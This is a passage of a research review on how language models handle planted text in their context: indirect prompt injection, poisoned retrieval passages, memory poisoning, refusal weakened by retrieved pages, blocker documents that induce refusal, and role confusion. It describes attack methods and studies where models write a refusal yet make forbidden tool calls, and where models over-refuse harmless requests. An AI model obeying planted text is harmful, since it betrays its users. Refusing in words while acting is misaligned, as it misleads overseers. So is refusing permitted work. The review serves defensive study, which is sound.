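# Can language models tell planted text from genuine text? Model-side robustness to malicious and false content in context

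## What is planted content, and how does it reach a model?

Planted content is text that an attacker has put where a language model will read it, to change what the model says or does. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Early chatbots read little beyond their developer's instructions and the user's messages. Current ones also read web pages, company files, emails and the output of other programs, and an attacker may have written any of it. The attacker may want the model to carry out an order, repeat a falsehood, or produce material it would normally refuse to.

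A *system-side defence* against planted text operates outside the model, for example by filtering out suspicious documents or limiting the actions the program may take. A *model-side defence* changes the model, mostly by training, so that it can read planted text and still do its job. How well a model-side defence can work depends on what text reaches the model and in what form.

### One stream of text

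The *context* is all the text a model has when it starts to answer: instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and tool outputs. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words, even though the parts look separate on a screen. A *chat template*, a fixed formatting scheme, combines the messages into this sequence, using markers to show each message's role and where it starts and ends. System messages contain the developer's standing instructions, user messages contain what the person typed, assistant messages contain the model's earlier replies, and tool messages contain the output of search engines, databases and other programs.

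The markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label. They don't separate that text from the rest, and a model follows the labels only as far as it has been trained to. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, trace the vulnerability to this design, in which applications mix the developer's instructions with third-party text in a single context and have no reliable way to preserve the boundary.

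Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but doesn't teach it to behave in any particular way. Post-training then shapes its behaviour through three main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good replies written by people or other models. In preference optimisation, developers collect pairs of replies labelled to show which is better, and adjust the model to make the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, a scoring program or a second model grades each try, and training reinforces whatever led to high grades. *Refusal training*, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, can use all three methods, as can training to ignore instructions in a web page.

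Outside text takes several routes into the context. The most orderly is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents and the model answers with them in its context. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, set out the standard mechanism. One encoder, f_Q, turns the question q into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Another, f_D, does the same for every document d in the collection. The system scores each document by how close its vector lies to the question's,

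s(q, d) = sim(f_Q(q), f_D(d)),

and pastes the k highest scorers into the context, where k might be five or fifty. The score measures likeness to the question. Neither truth nor authorship enters into it, and the usual RAG system trusts whatever comes back.

When a browsing assistant opens a web page directly, a program first converts the page to text. The conversion method matters because a page can contain text that visitors don't see, such as white letters on a white background, comments in the code, or notes in the headers, the technical fields that a server sends before the page. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 planted instructions from real pages and had 13 models summarise those pages in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received bare text, without code or styling, and in 1.1% when the page's code was left in. The second figure is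 less certain because raw code was too long for some models and a fifth of those runs ended in errors. However, the rate was also 1.1% for a compact snapshot of the page's structure, which caused few errors. Models seem to make some use of signs that a sentence is in an unusual place, when the conversion preserves those signs.

An attacker can also send planted text by email, which needs no search ranking, and an assistant that sorts the inbox will read it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, counts the tools a model uses as a route for attack, along with the data it reads, and adds that an attack may need no input from the user. Attacks through tools matter most for *agents*, models that act through tools, because a tool's description is also text in the context. The security firm Ox Security examined 542,207 software components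 between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the firm found planted instructions or doctored tools in 22% of the MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) and 26% of the agent skills (packaged know-how that agents load) that it had flagged. These percentages cover only components that already looked bad, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

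Stored memory is the most lasting route. Many assistants save facts about a user and put them back into the context of later conversations. In February 2026 Microsoft described companies that exploit this with "Summarize with AI" buttons. Each button links to the visitor's own assistant and fills in a prompt that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 of these prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. The technique's effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time. It is awkward to defend against because the instruction arrives in a *user* message. The role marker is correct because the visitor clicked the link, even though the visitor didn't write the prompt.

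### Three versions of one page

Suppose a shop sells cordless drills and runs an assistant on its website. A customer asks, "How long is the warranty?" The true answer is two years. The search step fetches ten pages from the shop, review sites and forums, and an attacker wrote one of the pages.

The attacker may have written a *planted instruction*. For example, the page may correctly give the warranty as two years but include a sentence, perhaps in invisible type, telling any AI system that reads it to send the customer to a rival shop. This attack is usually called *indirect prompt injection*, "indirect" because the attacker never types anything to the model. It succeeds if the model does something its user did not ask for, even if every fact on the page is true.

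The attacker may instead plant a false statement with no instruction. For example, the page might say, in the flat tone of a product manual, that the warranty lasts ninety days. A retrieved document that contains a planted false statement is called a *poisoned passage*. Munir and colleagues distinguish their subject from prompt injection by saying that they plant "a false fact, not an instruction". The page still has to be among the ten retrieved, and the model has to favor it over the other nine. If that happens, the model breaks no rule by repeating the statement, because its job is to read pages and report what they say. If the model also learned the true figure in training, it faces a *knowledge conflict*, meaning that its context contradicts what it learned.

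Or the page may contain dangerous material, such as directions for making a weapon from the drill's battery. A model with refusal training would decline to produce those directions if a customer asked for them. But when the page is in its context, the model only has to copy or condense them. The warranty question would not normally lead it to do so, but it might if the customer asked about the battery or requested a summary of everything the search returned.

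One page can combine these forms, but a defence against one may not work against the others. A model that has learned to ignore every order in a retrieved page has not learned whether to believe the sentence about "ninety days", because that sentence contains no order.

Poisoning of training data is a separate attack, in which the attacker slips text into the material a model learns from. This changes the model for all its users until someone repairs or replaces it. Planted content leaves the model unchanged and works only while it is in the context. The attacker also needs less access, since access to the documents is enough. A planted memory can affect responses for weeks, but it still counts as planted content because the system loads the stored text afresh each time. Users can therefore remove it without changing the model. Microsoft, which distinguishes memory poisoning from poisoning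 during training, advises them to look through their saved memories and delete any they do not recognise.

### What counts as a success

Researchers usually report an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. The rate is hard to interpret without the scoring rule. Munir and colleagues count a success whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the model's reply. Under that rule, a reply would count as a success even if it said that the warranty is two years and that one page wrongly gives ninety days. Khodayari and colleagues inspected all 5,200 of their replies by hand, which is slow but catches such cases. They also found six replies in which the model pointed out the planted instruction and then followed it anyway.

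The number of attempts matters as much. Some researchers count single attempts. Others count test cases, and score a case as lost if any of, say, ten attempts gets through. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 1% and k = 100 this comes to 63%, so a defence that looks nearly perfect on single attempts can do poorly against an attacker who tries many times. Real attempts are not independent. A text that failed once will often fail again for the same reason, which lowers the figure, and an attacker who learns from each failure raises it.

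Much of the evidence depends on whether an attack is static or adaptive. In a *static attack*, the attacker fixes the text before knowing the defence. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker revises the text against the particular defence until it works or the budget runs out. Munir and colleagues tried both on their own system-side defence, a set of filters between the search step and the model. On Natural Questions, a standard collection of queries, static poisoned passages succeeded 67% of the time without the filters and 3% of the time with them. When the attacker knew what sort of filters were in place and reworded the passages to suit, the rate rose to 32%. Adding a check in which a model compares each document with its own prior answer lowered the rate to 15%. The researchers also describe two stronger attackers, the stronger of which knows the filters' exact thresholds, but they tested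 neither.

### From Bing Chat to the open web

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea and the name of indirect prompt injection in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that once a model fetches documents, someone with no access to the conversation can steer the model by planting text it is likely to retrieve. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code. Their best-known target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page the user had open in the browser. Instructions on that page influenced the model even when the user could not see them. The paper listed web pages, emails, code repositories, images and stored memory as possible routes, and included data theft, emails that spread themselves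 and falsified summaries among the harms.

Researchers carried out all of those attacks to make a point. For the next three years, there was little evidence that anyone else was doing it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, could cite only scattered incidents, including a 2025 episode in which scientists used planted instructions to sway peer review of their papers. Hiding text by making it white on a white background is much older than the models. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, traces the technique to early efforts to fool search engines and reports its reappearance in a US court filing.

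In 2026, Khodayari and colleagues systematically searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. After checking the matches with a partly manual procedure, they confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387. About 70% were in places that a browser never displays. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, two-thirds already contained the text at that time.

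Most of the instructions were not very sinister. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of instances, and the most common was a request to return random numbers. In the Common Crawl portion, site operators had put about four-fifths of the instructions on their own sites. About 4,000 of the instructions in the full set were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted work from reuse, about 3,000 to unmask bots, and 13 to steal information. People may disagree about whether a site owner who tells AI systems to keep out is an "attacker". Either way, the model receives an order that did not come from the user whose task it is doing.

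Google published its own sweep of Common Crawl in April 2026. Most of the first matches were innocent, chiefly articles and teaching material about prompt injection, so Google's analysts had Gemini sort the matches by apparent intent and then had people review the result. The remaining matches were pranks, attempts to promote a business, notices to keep AI agents away, and a small number of efforts to steal data or delete a user's files, nearly all of them crude. Google repeated the scan on successive editions of the archive and saw malicious cases rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This widely quoted figure deserves some caution, because Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from dozens of pages or from thousands, and the archive leaves out most social media. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings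 with those of the security firm Forcepoint, which also saw no sophisticated campaigns but did find the same templates on many domains, which suggests shared tools.

Reports since then suggest that some attackers now seek money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. A more recent scan by the firm Signals Corps covered 217 million server responses from Common Crawl and found nearly 8,000 sites that addressed AI systems in their headers, according to IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*. That total includes harmless notices, so it cannot be compared with the earlier counts to show growth.

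All of these scans look for instructions, which tend to use recognisable phrases. A page that gives a two-year warranty as ninety days contains no such phrase, so a keyword search will miss it. The nearest thing to a count of planted statements comes from hiring. Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that a machine can extract but a human reader cannot see. About 1% of the résumés had such text. In more than 90% of those cases it contained no instructions, only lists of skills or invented experience, although Duke University's news item on the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, describes it as "hidden instructions". Some of it was probably meant for older software that matched keywords, as the résumés go back more than six years. The detectors looked only for hidden text, so they would have missed an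 applicant who invented a job and described it in visible text.

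## Does refusal training extend to retrieved text?

Most chat models already have one model-side defence, refusal training, which sometimes extends to retrieved text. A model that won't explain how to build a weapon may also decline to copy the explanation from a web page. But developers train refusal mainly on requests that users type, rather than on pages that a search step retrieves.

### What refusal training rewards

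Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write down the usual objective. The developer collects harmful requests x_h, each paired with a refusal y_r, and harmless requests x_b, each paired with a helpful answer y_a. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this sum small:

L = α Σ ℓ(x_h, y_r; θ) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(x_b, y_a; θ).

In supervised fine-tuning, ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the paired reply, so the loss falls as that reply becomes more likely. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much refusing counts relative to helping. In the reinforcement-learning version, a rule that checks replies for harm replaces the paired refusals.

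The refusal-training loss has no term for whether a statement is true or who wrote it. The model can lower the loss by using any feature that separates harmful training requests from harmless ones, even if the feature has nothing to do with harm. To find such features, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of harmful training requests. A request for help with breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one for help with opening it legally. They then gave refusal training to a version of Llama 3 that had lost its refusal behavior. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of the cleaned-up ones, and with four-fifths of the training weight on harmless examples, it still refused 71%. Rewording the cleaned-up requests until they barely resembled the originals lowered this to 45%,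 so the model had partly learned to refuse based on harmless details that the requests shared with the originals.

Declining a legitimate task because something in it looks suspicious is called *over-refusal*. Commercial models do this much less than these small research models, but they still do it. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones, so over-refusal is not simply a side effect of safety. One model, Airavata-7B, refused 41% of the harmless requests in a test that used alarming-sounding wording, and still complied with 12% of the harmful ones.

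Researchers have also looked for refusal inside the model. As a model reads, it holds a long list of numbers, an activation vector, for each token at each layer of its network. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that one direction in this space has a strong influence on refusal. To find it, one averages the activations over harmful requests, averages them again over harmless requests, and takes the difference, r. With r scaled to length one, subtracting each activation's component along it,

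x′ = x − (x · r) r,

makes the model refuse less. Adding a multiple of r makes it refuse even harmless requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise for eleven kinds of refusal, such as refusals over hate speech, missing information or things a model cannot do. They got eleven different directions, typically with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical, 0 unrelated). Yet pushing along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and mostly changed the style of the refusal.

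A model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the template markers that follow it. At the end of the instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the markers, they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. The two groupings did not always match. Deleting the markers lowered Llama-2-7B's refusal rate from 100% to 85% although the content of the requests had not changed, which suggests that refusal doesn't depend on content alone. These experiments used instructions without retrieved text, so they don't show how a retrieved page affects either signal, but they make it less surprising that adding pages could change whether a model refuses.

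### Harmful questions with documents attached

The simplest test is to ask a model the same harmful question with and without retrieved documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) did this in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* with 5,592 harmful questions and eleven models. For each question, they retrieved the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia, none of them planted, and used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to judge the replies. Unsafe replies increased greatly in eight of the eleven models. For Llama-3-8B, unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2% and spread from 7 of 16 risk categories to all 16.

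The retrieved documents contained no harmful answer in 94.7% of cases. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies 7.9% of the time with these safe documents and 31.5% of the time with unsafe ones, but because safe documents were so much more common, they accompanied about four-fifths of the unsafe replies. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe replies rose from 3.6% without documents to 11.4% with safe ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

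An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe replies. Sometimes the model turned harmless material to a harmful use, as when it used a passage about police GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit. Sometimes it added its own knowledge, although it was told to use only the documents. They suspect that the model doesn't refuse because a request to synthesise sources looks unlike anything in its safety training, and that it then draws on all it knows in order to be helpful. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

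Some of Gemma-7B's apparent safety with documents came from poor reading. In a test of whether reading ability mattered, it declined 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the text it was given, while no other model declined more than 5%.

An and colleagues had to use whatever documents the search step returned. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, removed the search step and chose the documents themselves. Their 346 harmful questions, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated from Wikipedia articles, cover twenty kinds of harm, from fraud to explosives. They gave each model every question in four conditions: with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents. Claude Opus 4.7 compared every reply with the known answer, and its verdicts matched human markers' verdicts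 on at least 95 of 100 sample replies. The table shows the percentage of replies that gave the correct harmful answer.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

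The "answer included" column is the most relevant to planted text, because it shows what happens when an attacker has put dangerous material in the context and somebody asks about it. Every model became much more likely to pass it on. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of correct answers rose from 6.4% to 41.3%, and Phi-4, the other relatively careful model, reached a similar rate. The rates of harm, which Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured separately by a vote of three safety classifiers, were lower. Some accurate replies were judged harmless because they described historical events, and others because they presented the material as educational, which seems a weak reason. The classifiers agreed only moderately with one another, but all of them showed broadly the same trends.

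The low figures for random documents are mostly not reassuring. When Phi-4 got a question about causing fatal car accidents and no documents, it declined and said that discussing such acts was inappropriate. When it got the same question with pages on botanical gardens, it replied that the documents did not mention the subject. Both replies count as refusals, but an attacker can get around the second by supplying a page that covers the subject.

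### Do harmless pages on the same topic weaken refusal?

The two studies disagree about how much harm safe documents cause. An and colleagues attribute most of the harm to them. In RAG-Safety-Bench, however, documents on the same topic that didn't contain the answer left the rate of harmful replies about the same or lower for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, and raised it only slightly for Phi-4. Qwen was the exception. It refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents, but when given related ones, it noted that they lacked the answer and then gave its own steps.

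Some of the difference may come from what counted as a safe document. An and colleagues labelled a document unsafe only if two automated judges both flagged it, so a page flagged by only one counted as safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser deliberately excluded the page with the answer. They also tested only small open models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, because sending their questions to commercial models would have broken the providers' terms. Their results therefore can't settle whether the effect on GPT-4o was real.

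A third study, *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), suggests that the choice of models matters too. The researchers paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and sorted the pages by stance, from warnings against the act to instructions for it. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Eight open models averaged 1.80 with no page, 2.91 with the most helpful pages, and 2.25 with pages that argued against the act. They averaged 1.72 with pages on unrelated topics, so length alone did not cause the increase. In one case, Qwen-2.5-14B wrote a bomb threat when given a fire warden's page about evacuation, but refused without it. Refusals returned when the researchers masked the topic-specific words.

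For the three models tested in both this study and RAG-Safety-Bench, the results partly agree. With pages that warned against the act, Qwen-2.5-7B's score rose steeply, from 1.97 to 2.90, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only a little and Gemma-3-12B's did not rise. The results disagree on neutral pages, which raised Gemma's score from 2.02 to 2.61. Of six closed models, two versions of Gemini rose by 0.61 and 0.39 points, and GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet rose by less than 0.1. Harmless pages seem to weaken refusal in some models and barely affect the better-defended ones, while pages that contain the answer are a more general problem.

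Nawal and colleagues also tested the effect of the request separately from that of the page. They gave Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, harmful requests paired with retrieved pages, and it stopped 86% of the pairs. When they kept the pages but replaced the request with a neutral one for a summary, it stopped 35%. Llama Guard is a filter, not the answering model, so this is indirect evidence about refusal, but it fits the training objective, in which the harm is in the request. The drill shop's customer who asks for a summary of everything the search returned is also making a neutral request.

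### Refusing in words, acting anyway

An agent can do harm through a tool call, such as opening a file or sending a payment, without writing anything harmful. Refusal training mostly supervises the written reply, which the model outputs separately from the tool call.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven open models that had a tool for fetching web pages on 296 harmful requests, each of which named a page to use. The model had to decide whether to call the tool before it could see the page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a genuine refusal in the same turn. This share ranged from zero for Mistral-7B, which rarely called the tool, to 47% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Fetching a page does no harm in itself, and a model that refused while calling the tool may still refuse after reading the page, but on average across the models,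 74.5% of the replies that followed a call were harmful.

The researchers also substituted neutral wording for the topic of a request (a controlled drug, for example), the requested operation (explaining how to produce it) or the demand for detail, while the page stayed the same. Neutralising the operation raised the rate of calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. So what the user wants done does affect these models' behaviour. But the rewording changed vocabulary as well as meaning, so the 19 points can't all be credited to an understanding of harm.

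More refusal training in plain text may reduce harmful tool calls, but the effect seems unreliable. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each of seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which involved a tool. In three models, harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 points while the models still used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests, so the training did transfer from written refusals to tool calls. Of the other four, two stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, one repeated fragments of tool calls, and one lost about a fifth of its legitimate calls. These are pilot results, from one training recipe and one run per model.

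The stakes are higher when the tool can reach private data. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models (as of February 2026) as assistants in six regulated fields, with simulated tools that could open patient records, legal files or passwords. Users asked for data they should not have, often using a known trick for getting round refusals. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its written reply 266 times but still made a forbidden tool call in 211 of those cases (79%). The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. When the system prompt told the model to check authorisation first, the rates fell to between 1% (Claude) and 31% (DeepSeek V3.2).

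Two features of the scoring qualify these numbers. Cartagena and Teixeira judged the text of the final message, after all the calls, so a model that opened a record, saw what it was and declined to share it counts as having refused in words but not in action. That late refusal still gives the patient some protection after a lookup, but it would come too late after a payment or a deletion. Much of Claude's lead also came from not using tools at all. With the plain system prompt, and counting only conversations in which a model made at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of cases.

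In these experiments, the harmful request came from the user, not from planted text. The lesson still applies to planted instructions because they are usually meant to trigger an action, and a tester who reads only the replies could record a refusal even though the model did what the attacker wanted.

### Planted text that sets off a refusal

An attacker may also want the model to refuse. For example, a restaurant owner might want an assistant to say nothing about the restaurant's hygiene record. A refusal is harder to catch than a lie because it contains no claim to check.

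Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that a single planted document, which they call a blocker, could stop a system from answering a question. An automated search repeatedly altered the document's text, sent the question to the system, and kept the changes that brought the reply closer to a refusal. Across six small open models, two collections of questions and two search encoders, blockers stopped between 28% and 73% of the questions that the system had answered before. The attacker needed to know the question in advance and to query the system many times. Blockers made for one of the six models seldom worked on another, succeeding at most 19% of the time. Models with higher scores on a standard safety benchmark were more vulnerable, which Shafran and colleagues attribute to such benchmarks partly rewarding reluctance to answer. However, some of the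 blocked replies amounted to "I don't know", which need not involve refusal training.

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes an attack that plants text resembling a harmful request, so that the model's safety training makes it refuse the innocent question beside it. Newer models largely resist this attack. When Li, Wang and colleagues retested it on questions from Natural Questions in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026), it blocked answers to 75% of them with Llama-3-8B and 6% with GPT-5.2. Shafran and colleagues' method blocked 64% and 22% with the same two models.

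In Li and colleagues' own attack, each document surrounds the subject of the question with an invented risk, such as a legal restriction, and leaves the model to conclude that it should not answer. The documents contain no instructions or odd strings of characters. One such document per question blocked answers to 69% to 95% of questions with GPT-5.2, depending on the collection, and 60% to 64% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On Natural Questions, the search step retrieved the document for 82% of questions and GPT-5.2 failed to answer 76%, so the attacker's main difficulty was getting the document retrieved. A filter that looks for planted instructions lowered that rate only to 73%, presumably because there was no instruction to find.

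The documents also worked on other models. Those that the researchers had tuned only against Llama-3-8B stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 83% of questions. Li and colleagues think this happens because developers train their models to refuse similar things. That would explain the result, but they count a question as blocked whenever the model declines or says it can't answer, and some of those replies may reflect doubt about conflicting evidence more than a judgement of danger.

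These attacks make it hard to improve robustness just by training a model to refuse more. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) pairs harmless and harmful questions with contaminated documents, and reports that refusal depends on both the user's intent and the state of the documents. A model made more sensitive to alarming pages may pass on dangerous material less often, but anyone who can write such a page can also make it refuse more easily.

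### The ninety-day warranty

Refusal training applies much less to the false warranty page than to any of these cases. "How long is the warranty?" is a harmless question, so in the training objective it belongs with the requests x_b, where the loss falls when the model answers helpfully. The reply "Ninety days" is equally harmless whether it is true or false, so a classifier that detects weapons, fraud or abuse would not favor "two years" over it.

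If the model became suspicious anyway and declined to answer, the customer would get no warranty term, even though the correct one was in the other nine pages. The attacker would have blocked the answer without trying to. To help the customer, the model has to compare the pages and favour the correct term, and it does not learn how from training with a loss that only sorts requests into those to answer and those to refuse.

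## Why do models obey text they were only meant to read?

The warranty page that tells AI systems to send customers to a rival shop contains nothing dangerous, so refusal training does little to make a model resist it. To ignore the order, the model has to treat the sentence as part of a page, not as a request from the shop or the customer. The role markers in the context indicate where the sentence came from, but a model can easily lose that information.

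### The same numbers for every author

A model first replaces each token with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. The table has one entry per token, so the word "recommend" gets the same numbers in the developer's instructions as in a stranger's web page, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Instructional Segment Embedding*. The model also gets each token's position, but at this stage only the markers at the edges of a message show who wrote it. The later layers have to spread that information to all the tokens in between. Wu and colleagues expect the signal to fade in long documents, and they warn that attackers can copy the markers.

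An ordinary computer's processor can mark a region of memory as non-executable, and it then won't run anything stored there. Language models have no such mechanism, only markers that they have been trained to follow. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls role labels useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that put instructions and data in one embedding space without enforcing a separation. The proof doesn't show how often attacks will succeed.

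Completely separating instructions from data would also be unhelpful, because whether a sentence is an instruction can depend on the task. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks when a company's next product will come out. An assistant asked to summarize the inbox should report the question, but one asked to reply to the inbox should answer it, unless a higher-ranking rule forbids sharing the date. A model that ignored every request in its data could not write that reply.

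### How a stranger can sound like the shop

Suppose the drill shop's developer has told the assistant to refer repair questions to a service partner. The planted sentence also tells the assistant where to send customers. The words have the same embeddings in both places, and the marker that identifies the planted sentence as tool output may be thousands of tokens away. The model could therefore mistake the planted sentence for another standing instruction from the shop, or for something the customer wants.

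Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a text's wording can outweigh its role marker. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's activations, which marker surrounded each token. This meant the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers. They then applied it to 200 real conversations in each of four open models. When they put users' messages inside tool markers, the classifier still gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88%, and the tool role never more than 20%. Text that sounded like a user's had similar activations to text marked as a user's.

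This confusion also predicted how often an agent obeyed a planted command. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages, varied the wording around it, and had an agent summarise the pages. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores from the classifier and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Some wordings may also have worked for other reasons, but the link held when they controlled for the role the wording claimed.

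For the system role, by contrast, the classifier's score fell steadily with distance from the start of the context, regardless of the markers. The assistant is therefore more likely to mistake a sentence deep in a retrieved page for the customer's request than for the developer's message. This is enough for the attack to work, because the assistant also follows customers' requests.

In all but one of the models studied, planted commands in their plainest form succeeded only 0% to 2% of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that models recognise familiar attacks but do not really track where text came from. That fits their results, although a classifier shows only what can be read from a model's activations, and the model may use information that the classifier misses.

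### The witness word

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned the problem into something measurable. They treat a model as a function g(s, d) that takes a task s and some data d and returns a probability distribution over replies. They then add a *probe* x, a short unrelated instruction, to either the task or the data. The separation score is the average difference between the two results:

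sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ].

Here D measures how far apart two distributions are, + joins two texts, and E averages over many combinations of task, data and probe. The probe x is part of the instructions in g(s + x, d), where the model should carry it out, and part of the data in g(s, x + d), where the model should only process it. A model that joined its two inputs into one text would reply the same way in both cases and score zero.

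Nobody can compute this score exactly, because there are too many possible replies. The researchers' benchmark, SEP ("Should it be Executed or Processed?"), instead checks for a *witness*, a word that should appear in the reply only if the model carried out the probe. In one case, the task is to judge the mood of a paragraph about a product launch, and the paragraph ends by asking what a group of crows is called. The witness is "murder", which a reply would almost certainly contain if it answered the question but would have no reason to contain if it only judged the mood.

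Each of the 9,160 cases runs twice, once with the probe in the instructions and once with it in the data. If the witness appears in 80 of 100 replies when the probe is in the instructions, the *utility score* is 80%. If it also appears in 60 of those 80 cases when the probe is in the data, the separation score is 20/80, or 25%. The witness is the answer to the planted question, so quoting the question doesn't count as obeying it. But the test can't distinguish a model that processed the probe as data from one that skipped it. If the task were to translate the paragraph, the model should translate the question about crows too, but it would still get full credit for separation if it left the question out.

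Nine models from 2024 or earlier had separation scores between 13% and 73%. GPT-4 scored 21% and GPT-3.5 scored 57%, so a more capable model was not necessarily better at separating instructions from data. These scores are probably too low, because the researchers put the data in the user message, and chat models learn to do what user messages ask. Telling GPT-4 explicitly which part was data raised its score to 95%, although GPT-4 had also helped to write the test. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven open models from 38% to 96%, but their average utility fell from 68% to 50%. Llama-2-7B's utility fell from 83% to 17%, which means much of its improvement came from following fewer instructions of any kind.

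### The same attack through another channel

*TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) found that a model that resists an attack in one place often fails to resist it in another, which should not happen if models track sources well. The researchers had Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, solve a school maths problem, then showed it a hostile text and asked for the answer again. The text could arrive as a follow-up message, a retrieved document, tool output, or a message from another agent. An attack succeeded if the model's first answer was right and its second was wrong.

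Against six saved versions of the model, all trained only against attacks in follow-up messages, 18% of those attacks succeeded. When the same attacks came in retrieved documents, 53% succeeded. For the untrained model, the rates were 41% and 66%, so training on one channel lowered the success rate in both but widened the gap between them from 25 to 35 percentage points. Four other open models, tested without any special training, had gaps of 22 to 27 points between their most and least vulnerable channels.

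The attacks worked better in documents than in messages, which is odd because developers usually want models to rank a user's word above a web page. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a document seems more authoritative, but they note that the text's format and position changed along with its apparent source. The kind of attack may matter too. Some of the hostile texts contained orders, while others presented a false "verified" answer or a faulty solution, and a model has some reason to give a reference document more weight than a casual remark when deciding what to believe.

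Their remedy, also called TRACER, makes the channel part of the training. In each round the model solves a problem, receives a hostile text through a randomly chosen channel, and answers again. Reinforcement learning then rewards the second answer according to a weighted sum of five scores:

r = 0.25 r_answer + 0.25 r_steps + 0.20 r_anchor + 0.20 r_revision + 0.10 r_length.

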